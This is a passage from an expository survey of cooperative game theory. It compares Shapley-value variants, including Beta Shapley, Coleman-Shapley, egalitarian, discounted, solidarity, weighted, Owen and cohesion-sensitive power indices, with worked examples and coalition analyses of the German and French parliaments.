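A product with no factors counts as 1. The formula gives the probability that exactly the players in S are present if we draw from an urn to decide who is there. The urn starts with α balls marked "absent" and β balls marked "present". For each other player, we draw a ball to decide whether that player is present, then return it with one more ball of the same kind. With three players, α = 4 and β = 1, the chance that both others are present is 1/5 × 2/6 = 1/15.

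The average of p is β ÷ (α + β), so a larger α favours small coalitions and a larger β favours large ones. Kwon and Zou's convention, which the rest of this discussion follows, reverses the parameter order used in most statistics textbooks. A Beta distribution with parameters (4, 1) therefore has an average of 1/5 here, compared with 4/5 in those textbooks. Formulas in later papers also differ. Li and colleagues print the exponents as 1 − β and 1 − α, which cannot be right for (4, 1), because the resulting curve has infinite area.

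The project's values depend only on the averages of p and p². With parameters (4, 1) these are 1/5 and 1/15, so A gets 12 × (2/5 − 1/15) = 4 and each helper gets 12 × (1/5 − 1/15) = 1.6. The table also covers other parameter settings, including all four that Li and Yu tested.

| Parameters (α, β) | Average p | A | Each helper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (16, 1) | 0.06 | 1.33 | 0.63 | 2.59 |
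| (4, 1) | 0.20 | 4 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| (1, 1), the Shapley value | 0.50 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| (10, 10) | 0.50 | 8.86 | 2.86 | 14.57 |
| (1, 4) | 0.80 | 11.2 | 1.6 | 14.4 |
| (1, 16) | 0.94 | 11.92 | 0.63 | 13.18 |

Each helper gets 1.6 under both (4, 1) and (1, 4). A helper adds value only when A is present and the other helper is absent. Swapping the parameters swaps the chances of presence and absence, so the chance that one is present and the other absent stays the same. Reading the parameters in the wrong order would therefore give the right values for the helpers but a badly wrong value for A.

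The sum α + β controls how much p varies. Raising both parameters equally from (1, 1) keeps the average at 1/2 but narrows the distribution, so the values move from the Shapley value towards the Banzhaf value, as the row for (10, 10) suggests. Similarly, every binomial semivalue with p strictly between 0 and 1 is a limit of Beta Shapley values. Kwon and Zou keep one parameter at 1 and note that (1, β) approaches leave-one-out as β grows. By symmetry, (α, 1) approaches the player's worth alone as α grows.

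The sum α + β also determines how much one player's presence reveals about another's. Given that one player is present, another is present with probability (β + 1) ÷ (α + β + 1). Under (4, 1), knowing that one player is present raises the probability for another from 1/5 to 1/3. Under (10, 10), it raises it only from 0.5 to 0.52.

### Coleman-Shapley values

In *Power Measures Derived from the Sequential Query Process*, Pritchard, Reyhani and Wilson show how to derive an individual measure from a collective one, such as Coleman's power to act. We compute how much the collective measure drops if a member's support stops counting, and rescale the drops so that a dictator scores 1. The project committee's power to act falls from 3/8 to 0 if A's support stops counting and to 1/4 if B's does. Rescaling doubles these drops of 3/8 and 1/8 to 3/4 and 1/4, the Banzhaf indices of A and B.

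Pritchard and colleagues also try another collective measure. They ask members for support in a random order until the supporters form a winning coalition, and treat a committee as more decisive the fewer members they need to ask. The project committee needs 2 1/3 members on average. The drops in this measure, again rescaled, give A 5/6 and each helper 1/6, or 10, 2 and 2 in the project itself. The size weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. In general they rise linearly with coalition size, which makes the rule the Beta Shapley value with parameters (1, 2). The procedure is much like Shapley's random order of arrival, but it measures how long the process takes and leads to a rule that favours large coalitions.

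Taking the drop in a collective measure applies the leave-one-out method to the group's power instead of its output. As with the project, the drops need not add up to the total, here the group's power. In 2019 Casajus and Frank Huettner therefore used the Shapley value to divide Coleman's power to act among the players, and called the result the Coleman-Shapley index. The calculation works for any game. We replace each coalition's worth with its expected worth when each member turns up with probability 1/2, double it so that a player who earns money alone keeps the full amount, and take the Shapley value.

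| Coalition | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth in the project | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Twice the expected worth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

In the new game, the leave-one-out values are 9, 3 and 3, which are the Banzhaf values of the project. The Shapley values of the new game are 5, 2 and 2, which are the Coleman-Shapley values of the project. They add up to 9, twice the project's expected worth when each player takes part independently with probability 1/2. For voting games, Casajus and Huettner proved that the Coleman-Shapley index is the only one that satisfies symmetry, the null player axiom, the transfer axiom and the condition that the values add up to twice this expected worth.

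The index can also be read as a probability. Suppose each voter takes an interest in a proposal with probability 1/2, and the interested voters then declare their support in a random order. A voter's index is the probability that, if interested, the voter is pivotal, meaning that their declaration turns the supporters into a winning coalition. In the project committee, A cannot be pivotal if neither helper is interested. If only one helper is interested, A is pivotal when declaring last, which happens half the time. If both are interested, A is pivotal in four of the six orders. The average over the four equally likely cases is (0 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 2/3) ÷ 4 = 5/12, and multiplying by 12 gives 5.

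Casajus and Huettner use their index to split a player's Banzhaf value into direct power and a power to threaten. The threat is the net amount that the others' Coleman-Shapley values would fall if the player left. If A leaves, each helper falls from 2 to 0, so A's threat is 4. Adding A's Coleman-Shapley value of 5 gives its Banzhaf value of 9. If B leaves, A and C each have 3, so A loses 2 and C gains 1. B's threat is therefore 1, and adding its Coleman-Shapley value of 2 gives its Banzhaf value of 3. The Shapley value splits the leave-one-out value in the same way. A's leave-one-out value of 12 is its Shapley value of 8 plus a threat of 4, because each helper would lose 2 if A left.

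Haimanko replaced the probability of 1/2 with a parameter q, so each player is interested with probability q and p is uniformly distributed between 0 and q. The average of p is then q/2 and the average of p² is q²/3, so A gets 12(q − q²/3) in the project and each helper gets 12(q/2 − q²/3). When q = 1, everybody is interested and the rule is the Shapley value. When q = 1/2, it is the Coleman-Shapley value, and when q = 0, each player gets what they are worth alone. For any q above 0, the values add up to 1/q times the group's expected worth when each player turns up with probability q.

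### What happens to the total when the quota rises

Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues are identical if their values add up to the same total in every game. This is because the total in a unanimity game fixes each member's value there, and those values determine the semivalue.

In a committee of five voters with one vote each, the totals depend on the quota as follows.

| Votes needed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
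|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.31 | 1.25 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| Coleman-Shapley (q = 1/2) | 1.94 | 1.63 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Beta (4, 1) | 2.5 | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Beta (1, 4) | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.43 | 2.5 |

The Shapley total is the same for every quota. The Banzhaf total is the expected number of decisive voters, which peaks at simple majority because random votes are most often close there. As passing a motion becomes harder, the Coleman-Shapley total decreases and the Beta total with parameters (1, 4) increases.

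Haimanko calls a rule total-power monotonic if its total never falls when more coalitions become winning. A small calculation explains which semivalues have this property. Suppose that one coalition of k members changes from losing to winning, in a committee of n. Each of its k members gains, because each is now decisive when the other k − 1 are present. Each of the n − k outsiders loses, because the coalition no longer needs anybody to join it. Adding up the gains and losses with their weights gives

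change in total = n × (α_(k−1) − α_k) ÷ (number of coalitions of k members)

where α_c is again the size weight for c others. The total never falls, whichever coalition becomes winning, exactly when the size weights never rise with size. For eleven players, the size weights of three rules that favour small coalitions look like this.

| Others already present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
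|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, p = 0.2 | 10.7% | 26.8% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 8.8% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Beta (4, 1) | 28.6% | 22.0% | 16.5% | 12.0% | 8.4% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Coleman-Shapley (q = 1/2) | 18.2% | 18.1% | 17.6% | 16.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 5.0% | 2.8% |

The binomial weights rise before they fall, so that rule is not total-power monotonic. The Beta and Coleman-Shapley weights in the table only fall.

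By Haimanko's theorem, which covers committees of every size at once, a semivalue is total-power monotonic if and only if the cumulative distribution function of p is concave. This means that the density of p never rises as p grows, and that no single value of p other than 0 has positive probability. The condition on the size weights becomes a condition on the density because the weights in a large committee follow the shape of the density.

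A second theorem of Haimanko's shows that these rules are exactly the mixtures of the q-family. We can cut a falling density into thin horizontal slices, each of which starts at 0 and ends at the point q where the curve drops below it. Each slice is therefore a uniform distribution from 0 to q, and mixing the corresponding Coleman-Shapley values in proportion to the slices' areas gives the rule. Each Coleman-Shapley value's total measures the chance that a random coalition wins, which cannot fall when more coalitions win.

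A binomial semivalue passes the test only when p = 0. A Beta Shapley value passes when α is at least 1 and β is at most 1, which includes (α, β) = (4, 1) and the Shapley value but excludes (1, 4) and (1, 2).

Whether a rule should have this property depends on what the sum is for. Suppose the project committee lets A pass motions alone. This makes motions easier to pass, so the power to act rises from 3/8 to 1/2. The Coleman-Shapley total rises from 0.75 to 1, while the Banzhaf total falls from 1.25 to 1. The fall looks wrong if we want the sum to measure what the committee can achieve, but it is right if we want the expected number of people whose vote matters, because A is now a dictator and the helpers' votes no longer matter. Haimanko's argument for the property is strongest for analysts who add up individual indices to get a group's power. But they could instead compute the group's power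 to act directly, and the argument would then be much weaker.

### How the parameter can reverse a ranking

Suppose X and Z can each do the same job alone, and it is worth 12 whether one or both of them do it. Y can add another 8, but only by working with Z. If each of the other players is present independently with probability p, X adds 12 when Z is absent and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is 12(1 − p). Y adds 8 when Z is present, so its expected contribution is 8p.

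| p | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

X ranks above Y when p is below 0.6, and the order reverses when p is above 0.6. The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree here, at 6, 4 and 10, because the game has no three-player dividend. Their agreement could be misleading, because both have an average p of 1/2 and comparing them cannot show what happens when the other players are more likely to be present.

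X is a substitute for Z and Y is a complement to Z, so their ranking depends on Z's attendance. An employer who expects Z to be at work most days should value Y more, and one who wants insurance against losing Z should value X more. Both contributions are linear in p, so only the average of p matters in this game. Under the Beta Shapley value with parameters (4, 1), X gets 9.6 and Y gets 1.6. With (1, 4), X gets 2.4 and Y gets 6.4. In the Coleman-Shapley family the average of p never exceeds 1/2, so X ranks above Y for every q. A user who chooses that family for its behaviour on totals therefore also fixes this ranking, probably without noticing.

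The spread of p can matter too. In the earlier game with the engineer, X contributes 6p and Y contributes 10p². If p has a Beta distribution with equal parameters (α, α), its average stays at 1/2. As α grows, the resulting value moves from the Shapley value toward the Banzhaf value, and X overtakes Y when α passes 2. In the Coleman-Shapley family, X is ahead only when q is below 0.9.

The ranking of two players can change more than once as p goes from 0 to 1. The gap between their values is a sum with one term for each coalition of the remaining players, and the weight of each term depends on p. By Descartes' rule of signs, which bounds the number of positive roots of a polynomial, the gap can change sign up to n − 2 times with n players, so only once with three. In a group of ten, X could in principle overtake Y and fall behind again several times. Once the size profiles are available, checking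 for this takes little computation, since a player's profile determines the binomial value at every p. If X leads at every p, then X leads under every semivalue. If the lead changes, the ranking depends on the choice of parameter, and the user has to justify that choice.

### Choosing a parameter

All three families satisfy every axiom that defines a semivalue. They also satisfy balanced contributions, meaning that player i loses as much when j leaves as j loses when i leaves. Both losses come only from the dividends of coalitions that contain both players, and a semivalue gives the two players equal shares of each such dividend. The families differ in which other properties they satisfy.

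| Family | Efficiency | 2-efficiency | Total-power monotonicity | What the user has to believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, p | Never | Only at p = 1/2 | Only at p = 0 | The others turn up independently, each with a known chance p |
| Beta, (α, β) | Only at (1, 1) | Never | When β ≤ 1 ≤ α | The others share one chance of turning up, which is uncertain in a way that α and β describe |
| Coleman-Shapley, q | Only at q = 1 | Never | Always | Each player is interested with chance q, and interested players join in random order |

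*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) notes that the Banzhaf value is the only 2-efficient semivalue. At p = 3/4, the two helpers in the project receive a total of 4.5 as separate players but would receive 9 if they merged. Moving p away from 1/2 to describe attendance more realistically therefore gives players a reason to merge or to stay apart.

The belief is easiest to justify when there are records. If a committee's members attend four meetings in five and their absences look unrelated, then p = 0.8 fits, and the binomial value measures what a member adds at a typical meeting. If absences cluster, for instance because everybody misses the same meetings in winter, a Beta distribution fits better. Its parameters then act like counts of past observations, with α for absences and β for attendances. The Coleman-Shapley family assumes more specifically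 that people come forward in some order, which makes more sense for support for a motion than for attendance at work. Without records, p = 1/2 and the uniform distribution both express ignorance, but they can rank people differently, as the game with the engineer showed.

Measurement error can also guide the choice of parameter, since the worths are sometimes noisy, as when v(S) is the accuracy of a model whose training involves chance. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues, which is roughly the amount of error in the worths that a ranking can tolerate. The proof allows for any pattern of errors. Intuitively, the errors could be largest for whichever coalitions carry the most weight, so it is safest to weight all coalitions equally.

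Li and Yu assume that the errors have a pattern. In their model the error in a coalition's worth is a product of random factors, one for each player, and a player's factor depends on whether that player is present. Let g be the variance of the factor for an absent player, h the variance for a present player, and k the covariance between the two, with k smaller than both g and h. They look for the semivalue that minimises the worst-case uncertainty in the players' values, which they measure by entropy. The answer is always a binomial semivalue, with

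p = (g − k) ÷ (g + h − 2k)

With more than three players it is the only answer. If g and h are equal, p is 1/2 and the result is the Banzhaf value. If k is 0, g is 1.5 and h is 0.5, then larger coalitions have smaller errors and p is 0.75. When k is 0, the formula weights each coalition in inverse proportion to the variance of its error, as a statistician would when combining measurements of unequal quality.

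Li and Yu call their noise model idealised, and their experiments found no semivalue that was best everywhere. Even with a better noise model, the p that makes the values most stable need not match the p that describes who turns up. If large coalitions are the noisy ones, a low p makes the values more stable, and in the game with X, Y and Z a low p ranks X above Y. For an employer whose staff are nearly always present, that ranking would be stable but wrong, because it would measure what X adds on days when Z is away.

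## Variants that relax the null player axiom or symmetry

The semivalues give up efficiency and keep Shapley's other axioms. A group with a fixed sum to share needs efficiency, but it can relax the null player axiom by paying players who add nothing, or symmetry by treating interchangeable players differently.

### The general form of efficient, linear and symmetric rules

In a game where one coalition of s players is worth 1 and every other coalition, including the grand coalition, is worth 0, a symmetric rule gives all members of that coalition the same amount and all outsiders the same amount. If the rule is also efficient, the players' amounts add up to 0, so the members' amount determines the outsiders'. The Shapley value gives one such pair of amounts, and every other symmetric, efficient rule gives a multiple of it. Let b_s be that multiple, which symmetry makes the same for all coalitions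 of size s. If only the grand coalition is worth anything, all these rules give every player an equal share, so b_n is 1.

Every game is a sum of multiples of these games, so linearity settles the rest. An efficient, linear and symmetric rule multiplies the worth of each coalition of size s by b_s and then takes the Shapley value. The formula appears in van den Brink and Funaki (2015), in *Implementation and axiomatization of discounted Shapley values*, who credit it to Driessen and Radzik:

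value of i = sum over all S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [b_(s+1) × v(S with i) − b_s × v(S)]

A user therefore has n − 1 multipliers to choose. Setting them all to 1 gives the Shapley value, and setting them all to 0 divides v(N) equally among the players. The multipliers control how far the worth of smaller coalitions moves the shares away from equality. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) uses other rules from this family to check whether an explanation of a machine-learning model depends on the choice of the Shapley value.

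By Shapley's theorem, every rule of this form other than the Shapley value gives null players a nonzero payoff in some games. A null player's payoff is the sum of (b_(s+1) − b_s) × v(S) over the coalitions S that exclude the player, where s is the size of S and each term has the usual Shapley weight.

### Discounting, mixing and solidarity

Joosten's 1996 dissertation introduced two one-parameter families of this kind. The discounted Shapley value multiplies the worth of a coalition of s players by d^(n−s), where d lies between 0 and 1, so smaller coalitions count less. The egalitarian Shapley value is a weighted average of the Shapley value and equal division. If the Shapley value has weight a, the worth of every coalition smaller than N is multiplied by a. Some papers use the same Greek letter for the weight on equal division that others use for the weight on the Shapley value.

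Nowak and Radzik derived the solidarity value, which has no parameter, from axioms in *A Solidarity Value for n-Person Transferable Utility Games* (1994). It keeps the Shapley weights but replaces player i's marginal contribution to a coalition with the average marginal contribution of all the coalition's members, so members who contribute more than the average support those who contribute less. Collecting the terms for each coalition shows that the multiplier is 1/(s + 1) for every coalition size s below n. *Shapley-Solidarity Value for Games with a Coalition Structure* (2013) traces the rule to work by Sprumont in 1990 and combines it with groups fixed in advance.

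The difference from the Shapley value is clearest when A alone produces 12 and B and C add nothing. Under the discounted rule with d = 1/2, A alone is worth 3, A with one other player 6, and all three together 12. A is equally likely to arrive first, second or third and receives 3, 6 or 12 accordingly, for an average of 7. B and C share the remaining 5. The table also shows the original project, in which A needs at least one helper.

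| Rule | Multiplier for s < n | A alone makes 12: A, B, C | Project: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 12, 0, 0 | 8, 2, 2 |
| Egalitarian, half and half | 1/2 | 8, 2, 2 | 6, 3, 3 |
| Solidarity value | 1/(s + 1) | 7.33, 2.33, 2.33 | 5.33, 3.33, 3.33 |
| Discounted, d = 1/2 | (1/2)^(n−s) | 7, 2.5, 2.5 | 6, 3, 3 |
| Equal division | 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

The discounted rule and the half-and-half mix give the same payoffs in the project because no player there can earn anything alone. With three players, both rules halve the worth of pairs, but the mix halves the worth of single players while the discounted rule divides it by four. In larger groups, the discounted rule gives small coalitions much less influence than the mix does.

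With two players, all three rules have a multiplier of 1/2 and coincide. *On Convex Combinations of Two Values* (Nowak and Radzik, 1996) gives an example in which two players earn 3 together, while alone the first earns 1 and the second earns nothing. The Shapley value gives them 2 and 1, and the solidarity value gives them 1.75 and 1.25.

### What replaces the null player axiom

Each rule has a theorem like Shapley's, with efficiency, symmetry and additivity or linearity, but with a different axiom about the null player.

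For the egalitarian values, *Null Player Neutrality in TU-Games* (Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano, 2026) uses an axiom about adding a game w, in which player i is null, to a game v. The resulting change in i's value may depend only on w(N), not on the worth of smaller coalitions in w. With linearity, this means that a null player's value depends only on the worth of the grand coalition.

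In unanimity games with n ≥ 3 players, every null player must then get the same amount c, whichever set T a coalition must contain to be worth 1. If T has t members, efficiency leaves 1 − (n − t)c for them to share equally, so each gets c + (1 − nc)/t. The result is a mixture of equal division, with weight nc, and the Shapley value, with weight 1 − nc.

The axiom does not require c to be positive. In the example above, a weight of −1/4 on equal division would give B and C −1 each and A 14. Casajus and Huettner (2013), in *Null players, solidarity, and the egalitarian Shapley values*, rule this out by requiring that a null player never get a negative amount when v(N) is at least 0. They also strengthen symmetry so that a more productive player cannot get less than a less productive one, which excludes weights above 1 on equal division. Together, these conditions leave exactly the mixtures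 with weights from 0 to 1. Ju, van den Brink and Funaki (2013), in *Reconciling marginalism with egalitarianism*, reach the same family by weakening Young's strong monotonicity to require only that a player's value not fall if v(N) and the player's marginal contributions all stay the same or rise.

For the discounted values, van den Brink and Funaki replace the null player axiom with one that gives 0 to any player who multiplies the worth of every coalition they join by d. When d is 1, this is a null player and the rule is the Shapley value. When d is 0, any coalition containing the player has worth 0, and the rule is equal division. When d is 1/2, a player who halves the worth of every coalition they join gets 0, while a null player gets a positive amount.

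Suppose A earns 12 alone, B earns nothing alone, and together they earn 6. The Shapley value gives A 9 and makes B pay 3 for the damage. The discounted value with d = 1/2 gives A 6 and B 0, so A bears the whole loss. This is hard to reconcile with paying people for what they contribute, but it makes more sense if the group has decided to support members who do harm, up to some limit.

The solidarity value gives a player 0 if the members' average marginal contribution is 0 in every coalition that includes that player. A null player can still get a negative amount. Suppose A earns 12 alone or with C, any coalition containing B earns 0, and C is a null player. The total to divide is then 0. C gets 0 from any mixture of the Shapley value and equal division, 0.5 from the discounted rule with d = 1/2, and −1/3 from the solidarity value, because C shares the loss that B causes by joining A and C.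 Of these rules, only the mixtures make a null player's payoff independent of what the others earn in smaller coalitions.

### Should somebody who adds nothing get anything?

Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues object to the null player axiom because it makes productive contribution the only reason for a share. They point out that this conflicts with John Rawls's view that the claims of the least advantaged should not depend on their output. It also conflicts with theories of justice that treat need or membership as a reason for a share. Applied to a whole economy, the axiom would justify leaving unemployed people out of national income. Nowak and Radzik call the Shapley value "rather severe" and suggest that friends might prefer the solidarity value, though they do not consider it a very good rule for purely economic models.

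These arguments concern how to divide income. They give no reason to change a measure of contribution, since B contributes nothing in the example, whatever B needs or deserves. A manager who used the discounted value to find out who did the work would see 2.5 for B and wrongly conclude that B had contributed. The case for paying null players is therefore strong only when the value is used to decide who should receive what.

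Even then, giving null players a share makes everybody's share depend on who counts as a member. Under the Shapley value, A's share stays 12 however many null players the group includes.

| A's share of the 12 | No bystanders | 2 bystanders | 10 bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Egalitarian, half and half | 12 | 8 | 6.55 |
| Solidarity value | 12 | 7.33 | 3.29 |
| Discounted, d = 1/2 | 12 | 7 | 2.18 |

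As the group grows, A's share approaches 6 under the mixture and 0 under the other two rules. A could earn 12 by leaving, so a voluntary group that used any of the three would probably lose A. These rules suit groups that people cannot easily leave, such as a country, or do not want to leave, such as a family.

The egalitarian value is easier to defend than the other two because the group can compute contributions first and then argue about how much to redistribute. A half-and-half mix amounts to a 50% tax on everybody's Shapley value, with the revenue shared equally. The egalitarian value also suits people who think that members should share in one another's good luck. In the earlier example of two unrelated businesses that earn 12 each, the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 12, and the half-and-half mix gives 7, 7 and 10. Unlike the rule that pays all non-null players equally, the egalitarian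 value is additive, so merging the accounts of the two businesses changes nobody's pay as long as all three people are members of the group in both.

### Bargaining when delay is costly

Bargaining provides another reason for giving null players a share, without appealing to justice. Van den Brink and Funaki adapt a procedure in which players first bid for the right to propose a division. The winner pays the bids and makes an offer. If anybody refuses, the proposer leaves with what they can earn alone, and the others start again with their worth multiplied by d, because time has passed. In equilibrium, each player gets their discounted Shapley value.

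Suppose d is 1/2 and A alone can produce the 12. If A proposes, B and C have nothing to bargain over without A, so A can keep everything. If B proposes and somebody refuses, A and C will bargain over 6, of which A will get 4.5. A therefore accepts 4.5 from B or, by the same reasoning, from C. The average of 12, 4.5 and 4.5 is 7, and the bids even out the differences so that A gets 7 whoever proposes. If delay reduces the amount only after the first refusal, the procedure leads to an egalitarian Shapley value instead.

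Calvo and Gutiérrez-López (2014), in *A strategic approach for the discounted Shapley values*, find it odd that only the first round should carry this cost. In their model there are no bids, and chance picks the proposer in each round. After a refusal, the same players try again with probability r. Otherwise the proposer drops out with nothing. Players also value money one round later at only a fraction f of money now. The average equilibrium payoffs are the discounted Shapley values with

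d = f(1 − r) ÷ (1 − rf)

If f is 0.9 and a refusal removes the proposer one time in nine, d is 1/2. If players are perfectly patient, f is 1 and the result is the Shapley value for any r below 1. If f is below 1, d approaches 0 and the result approaches equal division as the chance that a refusal removes the proposer approaches 0. Players gain from being able to threaten to withdraw their contribution when they propose and to delay the agreement when they respond. When removal is unlikely, their bargaining power comes almost entirely from the ability to delay, which they all have equally.

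Both models assume that the players are already negotiating and that only a proposer whose offer has failed can leave. A can earn 12 alone and would not normally choose to bargain with B and C, who contribute nothing, so the models explain the payments to B and C only if A has no way to avoid bargaining with them.

### Unequal weights for individual players

Without symmetry, a rule can use facts about the players that the worths do not contain. The simplest way is to give each player i a positive weight w_i and split each coalition's dividend among its members in proportion to their weights. Shapley proposed these weighted Shapley values in 1953, and Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet popularised them in 1987. They are efficient and additive, give null players 0, and equal the Shapley value when all the weights are equal.

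A larger weight does not always bring a larger share, so a weight is not simply a measure of bargaining strength. In the project, v = 12[AB] + 12[AC] − 12[ABC]. If A and C each have weight 1, B's share varies with B's weight as follows:

| B's weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 6.09 | 0.91 | 5 |

A larger weight gives B more of the 12 that A and B can produce together, but it also makes B bear more of the −12 for redundancy. Orders of arrival show why C benefits. We get the same values if we fill the order from the back, choosing the last player with probability proportional to weight, then the second to last from those who remain, and so on, so heavy players tend to arrive late. A helper who arrives late usually adds nothing, because the other helper has already done the job. In a project that needs all three people, arriving late is an advantage,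 and weights of 1, 10 and 1 would give B 10 of the 12.

Béal and colleagues describe a characterisation by Hart and Mas-Colell that generalises Myerson's balanced contributions. For any two players i and j, i's loss when j leaves, divided by i's weight, must equal j's loss when i leaves, divided by j's weight. In the example, A has weight 1 and B has weight 2. A's payoff falls from 7 to 6 when B leaves, and B's falls from 2 to 0 when A leaves, so each loses 1 per unit of weight.

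The weights have to come from outside the game, and the theory places few limits on them. Béal and colleagues cite the result that in convex games, which have increasing returns, the weighted Shapley values, including those with some weights at zero, make up the whole core, the set of divisions of v(N) that give every coalition at least its own worth. For example, if three partners earn 12 only when all of them take part, every non-negative division of the 12 is in the core, and some choice of weights produces it. Since weights can be found for any stable division of such a game, they are a persuasive argument for a particular division only if something independent supports them.

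Land ownership might determine the weights for farmers who work together. Béal and colleagues point out, however, that fixed weights go out of date when one farmer buys land from another. The proportional Shapley value described earlier adjusts to the purchase automatically.

### Players in fixed groups

Players sometimes act together, as the members of a party or a union do. The Owen value takes such groups as given and averages marginal contributions only over orders of arrival in which the members of each group arrive one after another. Player i's marginal contribution to a coalition therefore counts only if the coalition consists of whole outside groups and any number of i's own partners. Naudot and colleagues describe the Owen value as applying the Shapley value in two stages, first between the groups and then within them.

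If B and C form a group in the project, four orders remain: A, B, C; A, C, B; B, C, A; and C, B, A. A receives 12 in two of them, and B and C each receive 12 in one.

| Groups | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C together | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B together | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The helpers gain 1 each by acting together, because A can no longer play one off against the other. If A teams up with B instead, B gets 3 and C gets 0, because A and B can produce 12 without C. B and C still make the same marginal contributions in the game, so the Owen value is not symmetric between players in different groups. It remains symmetric within each group and between groups that play the same role.

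The last two rows show how much the scores depend on the grouping. A grouping is easy to justify when the groups are already on record, as parliamentary parties are. Naudot and colleagues suggest the Owen value for explaining a model whose input features share a source or have similar meanings. There the analyst chooses the groups, and a different choice can lower C's score from 3 to 0.

### Weights for coalitions that are likely to form

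A fixed group is an extreme assumption, because a coalition that contains only part of another group has no weight at all. Pitz and Ferraz (2026), in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices*, allow for degrees. Each coalition S has a non-negative number κ(S), its cohesion, which expresses how feasible the coalition is. The rule then averages player i's marginal contributions with weights proportional to

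κ(S with i)^b in the Banzhaf version, and

[s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × κ(S with i)^b in the Shapley version.

Each player's weights are scaled to add up to 1. The exponent b controls how strongly cohesion affects the weights. As long as every coalition has some cohesion, setting b to 0 gives the Banzhaf or Shapley value, while a large b puts almost all the weight on the most cohesive coalitions.

Pitz and Ferraz derive both versions from axioms and check the proofs with the proof assistant Lean. Their main axiom, adapted from the psychologist Duncan Luce's idea about individual choice, makes the ratio between the weights of two coalitions depend only on the ratio of their cohesion, raised to a fixed power. They acknowledge that this builds the formula into the assumptions, so the theorem is a weak argument for the power form. The axioms also do not determine the value of b.

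The resulting values are linear and give null players 0, but they are not efficient, because each player's weights are scaled separately. Pitz and Ferraz therefore divide by the total to obtain an index that is efficient but no longer additive.

In their German examples, Pitz and Ferraz measure a coalition's cohesion as 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between its leftmost and rightmost parties), with parties placed on a scale from 0 to 10. After the 1980 election, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, had three party groups, and any two of them had a majority, so the Shapley value is 1/3 for each. In 1982 the liberal FDP left its coalition with the centre-left SPD and joined the centre-right CDU/CSU. Pitz and Ferraz represent this by moving the FDP from 5.5 to 6.5 on the scale. With b = 1, the Shapley version gives these results.

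| | CDU/CSU | SPD | FDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| FDP at 5.5 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.376 |
| FDP at 6.5 | 0.387 | 0.218 | 0.394 |

Pitz and Ferraz interpret the fall in the SPD's index, from 0.285 to 0.218, as a loss of power that preceded any formal vote. The direction is plausible, but much of the fall comes from the rescaling. Before division by the total, the SPD's value falls only from 0.168 to 0.150. The rest of the drop occurs because the other two parties' values rise. Pitz and Ferraz also chose the FDP's two positions to represent the realignment that the index then reflects, so the example does not test the index.

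In the Bundestag elected in 2025, a majority needs 316 seats. The far-right AfD is the second-largest party, and the other parties refuse to govern with it. Pitz and Ferraz model this refusal by assigning a cohesion of 0 to every coalition that includes the AfD and another party.

| | CDU/CSU | AfD | SPD | Greens | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 208 | 152 | 120 | 85 | 64 |
| Shapley value | 0.400 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
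| Ideological distance, b = 1 | 0.436 | 0.222 | 0.229 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| AfD excluded, b = 1 | 0.545 | 0 | 0.319 | 0.065 | 0.071 |

Ideological distance alone has little effect, but excluding the AfD has a large one. The exclusion helps the CDU/CSU most, because no majority is then possible without the CDU/CSU.

The last row also shows a weakness of the method, which is that being close to a party that cannot help to form a majority lowers a party's index. The Left scores higher than the Greens, although it is further from the CDU/CSU. Both parties are decisive only when the CDU/CSU, the Greens and the Left govern together, so this coalition contributes equally to both. But the Greens are also close to the SPD, which gives more weight to combinations such as the SPD and the Greens, where the Greens change nothing, and this lowers their index.

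Excluding a party gives different values from removing it from the game, because an excluded party still counts as a player and so changes the size weights for everybody else. As b approaches 0 with the AfD excluded, the index gives the CDU/CSU 0.522 and the SPD 0.304. If we remove the AfD and take the ordinary Shapley value of the remaining four parties, with the same 316 seats needed, the CDU/CSU gets 0.583 and the SPD 0.25.

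The French example depends even more on how the analyst sets up the game. Pitz and Ferraz first treat the left-wing alliance in the National Assembly elected in 2024 as one player. If the other blocs refuse to work with either the alliance or the far-right RN, they hold only 243 of the 289 seats needed for a majority, and every index is 0. Pitz and Ferraz then split the alliance into the radical-left LFI and a group of more moderate left-wing parties, and exclude only the RN and LFI. A majority becomes possible, and with b = 1 the moderate left scores 0.384 and the centrist bloc 0.359. The result changes because the index takes as an input who refuses to work with whom, and that input has changed. Cohesion makes such judgements explicit, but the analyst still has to choose b and a number for every coalition.

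### What each family gives up

The comparison is with Shapley's four axioms, for games in general.

| Family | Axiom it gives up | What the user has to supply |
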